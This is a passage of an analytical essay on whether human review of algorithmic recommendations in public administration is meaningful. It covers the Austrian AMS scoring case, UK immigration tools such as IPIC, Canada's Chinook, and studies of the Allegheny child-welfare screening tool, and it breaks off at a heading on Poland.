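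In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited AMAS, the public employment service's (AMS) system for scoring jobseekers, from 1 January 2021, when its use was to become compulsory, unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that the internal rules left the final decision to advisers, but it considered that the rules did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review compliance with them. It also argued that interviews had become shorter and that advisers might adopt the score routinely.

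The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the authority, lifted the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and it found clear instructions that the adviser was to decide. The court considered the lawfulness of the processing to be unaffected by whether advisers would follow those instructions. On that reading, an agency could avoid Article 22 by instructing staff to make the decision themselves, even if they routinely accepted the algorithm's recommendation.

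### The last word is not enough

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the *SCHUFA* ruling, and on 21 December 2023 it set aside the lower court's judgment. If the score largely determines which group a job-seeker joins, and the grouping significantly affects her, calculating the score is an automated decision. This holds even though the adviser has the power to decide, since the bank in *SCHUFA* had the same power over the loan. Separating the score from the decision makes no difference if the separation may be only a formality.

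The judges also distinguished exclusive reliance on the score from the score being decisive, which the lower court had treated as the same thing. Training and instructions might show that the grouping did not depend exclusively on the score, but the score could still have been decisive. An adviser may read the file, talk to the job-seeker and think about the answer, and still choose the group the score indicates.

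In *SCHUFA*, one company produced the score and another used it, and the CJEU was partly worried that neither would have to explain the result. The AMS both produced and used its score, but the Austrian judges still applied the test, so it can also be used against any department that scores people and has its own staff confirm the outcome. In the rent case, if a court found that officials almost always followed the software's refusals, it could treat the recommendation as the decision. The department would then need a statute that authorised the automated decision and protected the claimant.

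Data protection law mattered more because job-seekers' other protections were weak. The court classed the AMS's counselling as a private-law service, not an exercise of state authority. Job-seekers had no legal right to a particular support plan or the measures in it, and a special Austrian rule on public authorities' interference with personal data did not apply. A person sent to the wrong group could hardly have challenged the grouping as an unlawful official decision in the way the rent claimant could challenge her refusal.

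The judges did not find that AMAS had broken Article 22. They sent the case back for a hearing because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered, how much it counted or how they were supposed to use the score. If the score proved decisive, the AMS would need legal authority for it. The judges saw none in the statute governing the employment service, but left open whether some other sufficiently clear rule existed.

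### How the remitted case ended

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found for the AMS again, this time after examining the advisers' role. Advisers always interviewed the job-seeker before deciding on an assessment. They could depart from the score, and had to where their own judgement differed, and AMAS could not later overwrite a correction. They could see an explanation of the score and ask a designated colleague to check its plausibility. The AMS monitored changes so it could step in if an adviser accepted every score, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints. The court said the assessment was the advisers' responsibility.

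The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. According to PPC Land, the judges answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, given the guidelines and controls. That answer is open to criticism because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, as the CJEU noted in *SCHUFA*, so missing evidence about advisers' behaviour ought to count against the AMS. The judges' reported reasons also concern how the AMS had designed the work, whereas the Wiesbaden finding concerned what banks did with low scores. Being able to correct the score, having corrections recorded and having someone to complain to are real safeguards, and few approving officials have all three. These safeguards make independent judgement possible, but they do not show how often advisers exercised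 it.

By then the AMS had already deleted the tool and its data, in the autumn of 2020, writing off work worth about €2.5 million. Compulsory use had never begun. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, told the press that it would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. According to Eurofound's database entry *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could attempt an extraordinary one.

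The regulator and the agency fought the case for five years over the system's design, and no individual job-seeker was a party. The regulator stopped compulsory scoring before it started, which is an advantage of treating Article 22 as a prohibition. The drawback is that the courts had to judge how advisers would behave in a system that never came into full use.

A related case suggests that Austrian judges are still working out the test. In a dispute over a credit score that reached the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the lower court had reasoned that the score need not actually have led to a contract or a refusal for a particular applicant, as long as it was decisive for that choice.

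According to the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026), the Austrian government has proposed amending the general law on administrative procedure to allow fully automated rulings, without requiring a human to make the final decision. The Austrian Economic Chamber defends the plan as a measure for simple, standardised mass procedures, but epicenter.works says the bill contains no such limit. Such a law would rely on the exception for decisions that legislation authorises. Under *SCHUFA*, it would have to provide for sound statistical methods, error correction, protection against discrimination, and human intervention for anyone who asks.

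### What regulators count as meaningful

The Austrian courts had few precedents to help them decide whether advisers' involvement was substantial. European data protection authorities had said in joint guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), was meant to make those phrases usable.

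The draft's first criterion is that assessors should be able to consider all relevant facts, including those the algorithm lacks, and to correct or disregard its data. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person lives at a protected address. A human would quickly recognise the innocent explanation in either case if the process allowed it. The mistake about the mother's savings in the rent case is similar, but to catch it the official has to be able to telephone the claimant or wait for a reply.

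Much of the rest concerns working conditions: workload, training, when the assessor joins the process, and the order of information on the screen. The authority also expects assessors to find numbers intimidating. An interviewer who senses that an applicant lacks leadership may begin to doubt that impression if an algorithm gives the applicant a nine, because a number is easier to defend than a judgement based on experience. Management can apply pressure more directly, as when an insurer lets its assessors know that they should not find for policyholders too often.

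The Dutch authority thinks agencies can generally organise meaningful human intervention well for rule-based systems, but it expects this to be harder with machine learning. Because people have biases of their own, it does not assume that more human judgement is always better. It also warns that a well-designed check may distract from a decision that is unethical to begin with.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines oversight as meaningful only if the human's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. An official who read every file and often overrode the software, but usually for the worse, would fail this standard, yet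 a court applying Article 22 would probably not call her decisions solely automated. This difference shows why the paper disclaims any legal interpretation. The legal test is who made the decision, and the EDPS also considers whether the human's involvement did any good.

Among officials who nearly always agree with the software, the paper distinguishes those who weigh the evidence from those who accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. In the second case, the process is in effect automated. Because motives are hard to see from outside, the EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating on its own and put effective oversight in place. That would shift some of the burden to the agency, but only once someone had shown that staff relied heavily on the system, which was the point in dispute in Austria.

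The supervisor is also sceptical about formal permission to disagree. Staff may follow a recommendation they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. An agency that relies on staff being able to override the system, as the AMS did, would do well to find out whether they feel safe doing so.

### The British replacement for Article 22

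Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, replace the general prohibition on fully automated significant decisions with a general permission. The old approach still applies mainly to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may fully automate other significant decisions if it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

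A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This puts into statute the qualitative judgement that European regulators had read into the word "solely", and makes it hard to defend approving a recommendation without reading it. But it does not settle whether the decision is the recommendation or the official's approval. The CJEU decided *SCHUFA* after its rulings had stopped binding British courts. Judges may take the case into account, but they could instead hold that the approval is the decision and ask only how meaningful the official's involvement was.

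Data protection law would now allow the department in the rent case to refuse the claim using software alone, provided the claimant got the safeguards. If an official is meaningfully involved, those safeguards no longer apply, because the claimant is assumed to have already had human judgement. She is worst off if a court accepts a hurried approval as meaningful involvement, because then she has neither the safeguards nor much human judgement.

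Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Ministers could use this power to exclude approvals made in bulk. They could also declare a minimal review sufficient, which would work much like the Australian deeming provisions.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply even when a system only advises an official, because they are not limited to "solely" automated decisions. They apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a simple savings threshold would fall outside it.

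Article 14 applies chiefly to the developer, who must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also keep the system's logs and inform people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

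These articles put the duties on the developer and the agency, not on the individual overseer. If a benefits office gave an untrained official two minutes per file and no way to reverse a result, the Act would direct attention to the people who bought the system and arranged the work. But the Act sets no rate at which overseers must depart from the output, so an agency could meet every formal requirement while its officials approved nearly everything. In January 2026 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to public bodies about how the Act and the GDPR fit together, and observed that they were turning to AI more often amid budget cuts (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026). An agency that buys software to save staff time has a reason to limit the time spent on oversight.

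Under the Act as passed, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027, and according to *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting*, negotiations over the proposal were still under way in 2026.

The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so if an official had approved a software recommendation, a court would still have to work out whether the official or the software made the decision.

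## British and Canadian immigration tools: officers who accept or reject a recommendation

Staff who enforce immigration law in the UK use a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step to take against a person who may have no right to stay. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Home Office says that the caseworker, not the program, makes the decision.

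Campaigners and solicitors spent several years requesting documents about IPIC before the Home Office released its staff manuals and a data protection assessment, both heavily redacted. The fullest account of these documents is in Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator. Privacy International, a London campaign group, opposes much of what the Home Office does with migrants' data and reads the manuals as an opponent, but it usually makes clear when it is guessing at redacted text.

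### What IPIC recommends

IPIC is a rule-based system. Each "business rule" includes or excludes people according to fixed conditions and then recommends an action, and the Home Office has confirmed that the program does not use machine learning. The department piloted three rules in 2016 and has added others since 2019. From the manuals, inspection reports and policy documents, Privacy International identified sets of rules for:

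- preparing people for removal from the UK
- dealing with people whose applications to the EU Settlement Scheme have failed
- moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting
- deciding what to do with people who report regularly to the Home Office, including whether to detain them when they next report
- tracing people who have absconded
- passing people's details to other public bodies, which may then charge them for medical treatment or stop their benefits

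The rules use a person's nationality, addresses, travel, criminal offences, past detention, associations with other people, and markers for poor health or vulnerability. They also use recorded barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim.

Before caseworkers see any recommendations, a user with manager-level access to the program sets up a work group for a particular type of action. Under the rules on removal and digital reporting, users can filter the list by age or nationality, and the department's equality assessment mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. So the choice of whom to pursue first may depend on a filter that someone applied to a whole group, and the caseworker who later accepts a recommendation may have had no part in that choice.

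The caseworker's screen has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. According to the manual, caseworkers handling removals should also check the main casework databases before deciding whether IPIC has "appropriately recommended the individual". Privacy International found no guidance on which records to examine or how to weigh them. The lack of guidance matters most for detention, where an official must consider how long removal is likely to take, what risk the person poses and how vulnerable they are.

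### What it costs to disagree

A caseworker can accept a recommendation without explaining why. To reject one, the caseworker must choose a reason from a drop-down list, which includes "reason not listed", and may add a note. Under most of the rules, the caseworker can instead put the case on hold, which also requires a reason. The manual on removals describes a hold as temporary, for instance while a caseworker consults a manager.

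Writing a reason takes little time in a single case, but the time adds up over many cases, especially in a department trying to clear a backlog. It also exposes the caseworker to more scrutiny, because a manager can disagree with the reason given for rejecting a recommendation but has no reasoning to question when the caseworker accepts one. A caseworker with doubts but no firm objection may therefore find it safer to accept.

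Under the removal rules, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update the other databases, or IPIC may recommend the same person again. Caseworkers have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance, so they have less time to correct a mistaken acceptance, which could harm the migrant more than a mistaken rejection. The shorter limit may have an operational reason, since the department can't act on an acceptance while it can still be changed.

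The manual for sharing data with other public bodies puts more direct pressure on decisions by telling managers to inform the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International could not find out how many rejections would count as too many, and it describes no equivalent instruction about acceptances.

The Home Office asks caseworkers for reasons so that it can find faults in the rules and the data, which is a respectable purpose. If caseworkers rejected recommendations without saying why, nobody could tell whether the cause was a bad rule or an out-of-date address. Accepting a recommendation can also create work. Under the digital reporting rules, for example, staff have to set the person up on the system themselves. The manuals therefore make it harder to reject a recommendation at the moment of choosing, but accepting one is not always less work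 overall.

Privacy International reports that the Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot found an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. The evaluation also found that users who rejected a recommendation chose "not listed" disproportionately often. Privacy International takes the higher acceptance rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the recommendations had improved. The department would have to give a sample of accepted cases to experienced staff who had not seen the recommendations, and compare the answers, to tell which explanation was right.

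### The Home Office's case and the complaint against it

The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the position the Home Office took in a dispute over how much of the documents it had to disclose. The department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. It said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system, and that it checks the data and rules every year using a random sample. It also said that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should deal with next, not whether to grant an application or bail.

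The extra step after acceptance is a better safeguard than many approving officials have, if someone thinks about the case at that point. If the caseworker merely copies the accepted action into another system, the step only adds delay. The annual check is useful for finding faulty rules. As the department described it, though, it covers the program and its data, but not whether caseworkers notice when a recommendation is wrong.

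Privacy International disputes the description of IPIC as a way of ordering work, because a recommendation that someone is suitable for detention on reporting concerns what to do to that person, even if an official takes the final decision. The Home Office also told the regulator that IPIC involves no profiling. According to the complaint, however, the Home Office accepted in its own data protection assessment that IPIC does involve profiling, which could have legal or similarly significant effects.

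Privacy International argues in the complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, that the human review may be too weak to stop the decisions from being solely automated under data protection law. Besides *SCHUFA*, it relies on a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human checks on drivers whom its software suspected of fraud were no more than a "symbolic act". Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the necessary knowledge, and drivers had no chance to give their side. People whom IPIC selects are in a similar position, since the Home Office does not tell them about the recommendation.

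The Home Office still says that AI does not replace human decisions. It gave this reply, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, after the campaign organisation Open Rights Group published a report in October 2026 on AI in the immigration system. The report mentioned IPIC, but the Home Office's reply concerned asylum tools.

### A review that could not end the tagging

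The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which left officials much less to decide. The Home Office requires some people on immigration bail to wear a GPS ankle tag and reviews the requirement every three months. From November 2022, caseworkers used the tool for these reviews. They entered details of the person's offence, vulnerabilities and compliance with bail, and the tool recommended either keeping the ankle tag ("red") or switching to a handheld tracker ("green"), but could not recommend ending monitoring.

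The tool also gave each person a harm score, which set a minimum period on each device. For a score of at least 400, usually corresponding to a prison sentence of about six years, the minimum was 12 months on the ankle tag and 30 on the handheld tracker. The Home Office called these periods indicative, but according to Privacy International, a caseworker who thought the score exaggerated the danger could not move the person to a handheld device early. Caseworkers supplied the facts for the score but could not control how the tool combined them, and the department has never published the calculation.

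Between 22 May and 14 August 2023 the department carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 per cent of cases. A low figure is to be expected, because the law requires monitoring for people facing deportation unless it would be impractical or breach their human rights. Privacy International treats the figure as evidence of poor human oversight, but this legal requirement makes that evidence weaker. The tool's design is stronger evidence, because the standard review form offered no option to end monitoring, even though the High Court had treated the quarterly review as the way the department makes sure that monitoring remains lawful.

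The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Yet in May 2024 it told a solicitors' firm that a support tool had provided a recommendation in their client's case, and it still said in its January 2025 bail policy that officials might have such a recommendation. Tagged people and their lawyers therefore cannot be sure whether software is still used in the reviews.

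### What the regulator has done

In November 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a tool that only recommends and does not make automated decisions. But the ICO was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and it held that disclosing them could help people evade immigration control. It noted that many of the arguments about data protection law were not directly relevant to that question. The department can cite the decision to support its position, but the ICO had not examined how caseworkers behave.

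Privacy International has asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported in August 2025 that the regulator was investigating, but did not quote the regulator. The ICO does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the law on automated decisions has become more permissive. Privacy International argued before the change that both tools would breach the new rules too, because they use health data and other especially sensitive information without meaningful human involvement.

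The ICO did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026 over another system, Helios, which holds watch lists for border officers. Under the previous system, a special team corrected errors in real time. When Helios replaced it in October 2024, officers could no longer amend a record and had no proper way to report that it was wrong. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* explains that people were wrongly detained for extra checks because of inaccurate information. By March 2026, officers had reported more than 6,500 incidents through a temporary system, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

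The reprimand is relevant to IPIC, although Helios is not a recommendation tool. Border officers often knew that a record was wrong. The ICO reprimanded the department for introducing a system that the officers could not correct, and did not blame them for acting on the record.

### The duty to inquire

A migrant whose case has had meaningful human involvement must rely on ordinary public law. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, Huq (2026) argues that public law already contains a suitable duty, from the 1976 *Tameside* case about grammar schools.

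After a local election, Tameside council dropped a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives. It then had little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary, who could intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably, decided that it was and ordered the council to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without their cooperation.

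Huq would apply the same duty to an authority that relies on AI. Where a system materially influences a decision, the authority should look beyond the facts of the case and ask whether the system is suitable and reliable enough for the task. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output. Huq is thinking mainly of machine learning, where reliability depends on the training data, the design and the testing, but the *Tameside* duty applies whatever the technology. For a rule-based tool like IPIC, the authority would need to know whether the rules match the law, whether the records behind them are accurate, and what mistakes caseworkers have found.

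The courts do not enforce the duty strictly. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that deciding what inquiries to make is primarily up to the authority. A claimant cannot succeed just by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, which means the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

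Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is enough for AI. He thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. He argues that if an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, the system's reliability may become central to the decision, and it would then be irrational for the authority to know nothing about it. He also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

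A judge could adopt Huq's approach without changing the standard of review, but it would probably achieve little against IPIC. The Home Office could point to its pilot evaluation and annual samples, and a court applying *Plantagenet Alliance* would be unlikely to find that no reasonable department could have been satisfied with them. A claimant would do better with evidence that officials knew of frequent errors and did nothing. The approach is stronger against the harm score, because the score set a minimum period that the caseworker could not shorten. Nobody could rationally rely on the score to that extent without knowing whether it measured danger.

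Huq also makes the amount of inquiry depend on the amount of reliance, and the Home Office disputes how much it relies on IPIC. As long as the department can say that IPIC only puts cases in order, it can say that it need not find out much about IPIC. To show otherwise, a migrant would need acceptance rates and case records that only the department has. Under Craig's suggestion, a claimant could start from the effect on the person's rights, and detention clearly affects liberty. But judges would then have to assess how well a program was tested, which judicial review equips them poorly to do.

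### Who could make the inquiries

A caseworker could hardly make the inquiries that Huq describes. The caseworker can compare a recommendation with the person's file and notice, for example, that an asylum claim is still pending. But the recommendation and the file draw on the same databases, so if the data are wrong, the file may seem to confirm a wrong recommendation. The versions of the manuals that the Home Office has released also do not give caseworkers the error rate of a rule.

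The Windrush scandal shows how an error of this kind can affect a whole group. Many people who had come to Britain legally from the Caribbean decades earlier had no papers to prove it, and the Home Office treated them as illegal immigrants. A caseworker looking up one of them would have found no record of permission to stay and might reasonably have thought the case straightforward. Only someone who examined the records as a whole could have known that they were incomplete for an entire generation.

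In April 2018 the Home Office suspended the sanctions it applied by sharing migrants' details with other public bodies, a form of data sharing that IPIC supports. It reinstated them three months later with new safeguards. Privacy International, citing an official inspection, reports that by January 2020 the Home Office was limiting bulk sharing to people born after 1 January 1989, because it was confident that they would have documents or that official records would show their arrival. Staff also checked a sample of 100 cases a month to see whether the rules were working. No individual caseworker could have made these inquiries into the system's reliability.

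*Tameside* fits this division of labour fairly well, because the duty in that case fell on a minister whose department could gather information for him. The *Carltona* principle makes the caseworker's decision the minister's in law, but that does not mean the caseworker knows what the department's analysts know. Under a workable version of Huq's duty, the department would therefore test the system and tell caseworkers about its known weaknesses, and each caseworker would inquire into the individual case. If the department failed to test the system or to tell caseworkers about its weaknesses, a careful caseworker could not make up for it, and every decision that relied heavily on the faulty system would be open to challenge.

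### Canada: triage before the officer and a summary on the screen

Canada's immigration department uses two kinds of software on visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system that sorts temporary resident visa applications from abroad by risk, so that the department can set priorities for processing them. The department calls this "advanced analytics", a label that usually refers to models built from past data. The other program, Chinook, has been in use since 2018 and is based on Microsoft Excel. It condenses complicated files into a simple view so that officers can decide faster. The department says that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions.

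IPIC gives a caseworker a definite recommendation that they can reject, whereas Chinook gives an officer a summary, with no recommendation to override. Chinook influences the decision through what that summary includes. If it leaves out an employer's letter and the officer does not open the full file, the officer will decide without knowing that the letter exists. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers relied on the condensed information and on standard refusal templates, so their reasons seemed "very generic" and unconnected with the applicant's evidence. The triage system influences how the department handles an application before an officer considers its merits.

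The Federal Court of Canada considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). An officer had refused a work permit to the applicant, who argued that the software had in effect made the decision and that nobody had shown it to be reliable. The court dismissed the case. It held that the evidence showed an officer had made the decision, even if software had helped to assemble the material, and that the use of AI did not change the court's task of deciding whether the procedure had been fair and the decision reasonable.

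The judgment keeps responsibility with a person who must be able to justify the refusal, and it does not excuse the department for a bad one. A court can set aside a refusal if the officer's reasons ignore important evidence, whether the officer overlooked it in a paper file or never saw it in Chinook. But this approach leaves little room for the inquiry that Huq wants. A refusal may look reasonable even though the summary omitted something or the triage system misrouted the file. If the court looks only at the officer's decision and the record behind it, the software's reliability will matter only when its faults appear there.

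Das and colleagues compared the official account of the triage system with what applicants say about the visa process. They took the official account from the government's published impact assessment and a review of the system by Canada's National Research Council. Departments complete the impact assessment by answering mostly fixed-choice questions about such things as the system's effect on people's rights and whether a human oversees it. The answers produce a weighted score that places the system at one of four impact levels and determines which safeguards it needs. The researchers examined what the documents said about bureaucratic procedure, human discretion and the algorithm. They then analysed Reddit discussions, using quantitative and qualitative methods, to see how applicants understood their experiences.

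They found that the published documents did little to help applicants understand decisions. Applicants worked out their own theories by comparing refusals with strangers online. The official account described a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences varied with their country and its place in the international system of visas and travel. The impact assessment did not properly capture the serious consequences of long waits for applicants.

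The study is good evidence of how little the official documents explain to applicants. It cannot show how often officers rely on Chinook or are influenced by the triage, because people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants and seldom know what software the department used on their files. This lack of information also affects applicants' legal position. *Haghshenas* allows them to challenge an officer's reasoning, but someone who receives a generic refusal may be unable to tell whether the officer rejected the evidence or never read it.

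## Child protection, job centres and policing: how often officials depart from the score

The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations, but figures exist for three other systems. In the United States, staff overrode about a third of the strongest warnings from a child-protection score. Early figures from Polish job centres show that counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred of a profiling tool's results. Spanish police changed about one in twenty results from a domestic violence risk score. These rates mean little unless we know whether the officials changed the right cases.

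### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose the software in the rent case makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a claim. 100 of them are wrong, and officials change 50 of the 1,000. The department can truthfully report that staff accept 95 per cent of recommendations, whether the 50 changes corrected half the errors or replaced 50 correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

| Where the 50 changes fall | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong decisions left |
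|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 50 |
| At random | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 140 |
| All on right outputs | 0 of 100 (0%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 150 |

The two middle columns show the share of wrong outputs that officials override, which measures how well they catch errors, and the share of right outputs that they override, which measures how often they introduce new ones. Without officials, there would have been 100 wrong decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, officials reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their changes are to wrong outputs. When software sorts people into several groups, more than half may not be enough, because an official who rightly doubts a result may replace it with another wrong one.

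Agencies can't calculate either rate without knowing which outputs were wrong, and they seldom know this. With predictions, it may not even be clear what "wrong" means. A child with a low risk score may come to harm even though the score was a fair estimate from the facts available.

### Allegheny County: wrong numbers on the screen

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers estimate these two rates more closely than is usually possible. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-welfare hotline screeners, who decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation.

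According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the first version was a machine-learning system trained on the county's records of reports from 2010 to 2014. For each child, it estimated the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home and the probability that someone would report the child again. It used demographic data and records of welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services for both the children and the adults in the case. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the report.

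The screener saw that number without any explanation. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still close it without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for parts of families' histories. This made some of the scores shown to screeners wrong, though most were equal or close to the correct figure. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

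Screeners overrode the mandatory label, declining to investigate, in 34 per cent of all the cases that carried it and 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. The rate for correct labels must be slightly below 34 per cent, since the overall figure includes the false ones. Staff could evidently tell correct labels from false ones to some degree. They still investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, although many of these may have had fairly high scores even after correction.

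Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Automation bias would instead have led them to follow the displayed score despite other information.

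The investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The screeners did take some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

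The Allegheny result is good evidence that staff can catch bad data, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a bad model. The fault corrupted facts that screeners could look up for themselves. If a model instead gives too much weight to a family's past use of public services, the screener's records contain the same history, and there is no correct figure to find. A lesser reason for caution is that the recalculated scores sometimes drew on facts that had changed since the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child, so they were an imperfect record of what the screen should have shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered much less than the zeros.

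### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked in 2022 whether the Allegheny screeners widened or narrowed the gap between Black and white children. They compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk and nobody else. The county then told them their data contained errors and sent a better set. They repeated the comparison with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

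On the corrected data, the rule would have led to investigations of 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the algorithm's disparity.

That comparison is with full automation, which the county never used. Before the tool existed, screeners investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, so the actual gap narrowed only from 7.8 percentage points to 7.1. The screeners appear to have prevented a disparity that full automation would have caused, but left the existing one much as it was. Full automation would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, which may explain some of the difference.

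The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it (51.0 per cent against 46.5). In the corrected data, it was less accurate (48.4 per cent against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues now think neither comparison supports a clear conclusion. One problem is that accuracy here means agreement with the outcomes the tool predicts, and an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal. Screeners also do not accept those outcomes as the measure of a good decision. The two rates in the rent example cannot be calculated without agreement on which outputs were wrong.

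### The Allegheny tool today, and a trial elsewhere

Both Allegheny studies describe a version of the tool that the county has since replaced. *Developing predictive risk models to support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019), published by Allegheny County, dates version 2 to December 2018. The county still presents the tool as in use, and its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years. The 2019 document states more exactly that the tool predicts placement in foster care. The authorities make that placement, so the score partly forecasts their own behaviour.

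The best recent evidence is a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of social workers consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of 4,681 cases. The teams did not have to look at the score, and no score triggered a mandatory label. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

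Children in the group with access to the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could pay more attention to what had changed in the home. Counting only how often the teams followed the score would have missed most of the benefit.

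The trial was part of a research programme led partly by the tool's developer, although Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance. They could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they could only estimate that workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm by itself. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups appeared to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant. The trial does show that a tool can improve decisions while officials remain free to disregard it.

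### Poland: one change in 170

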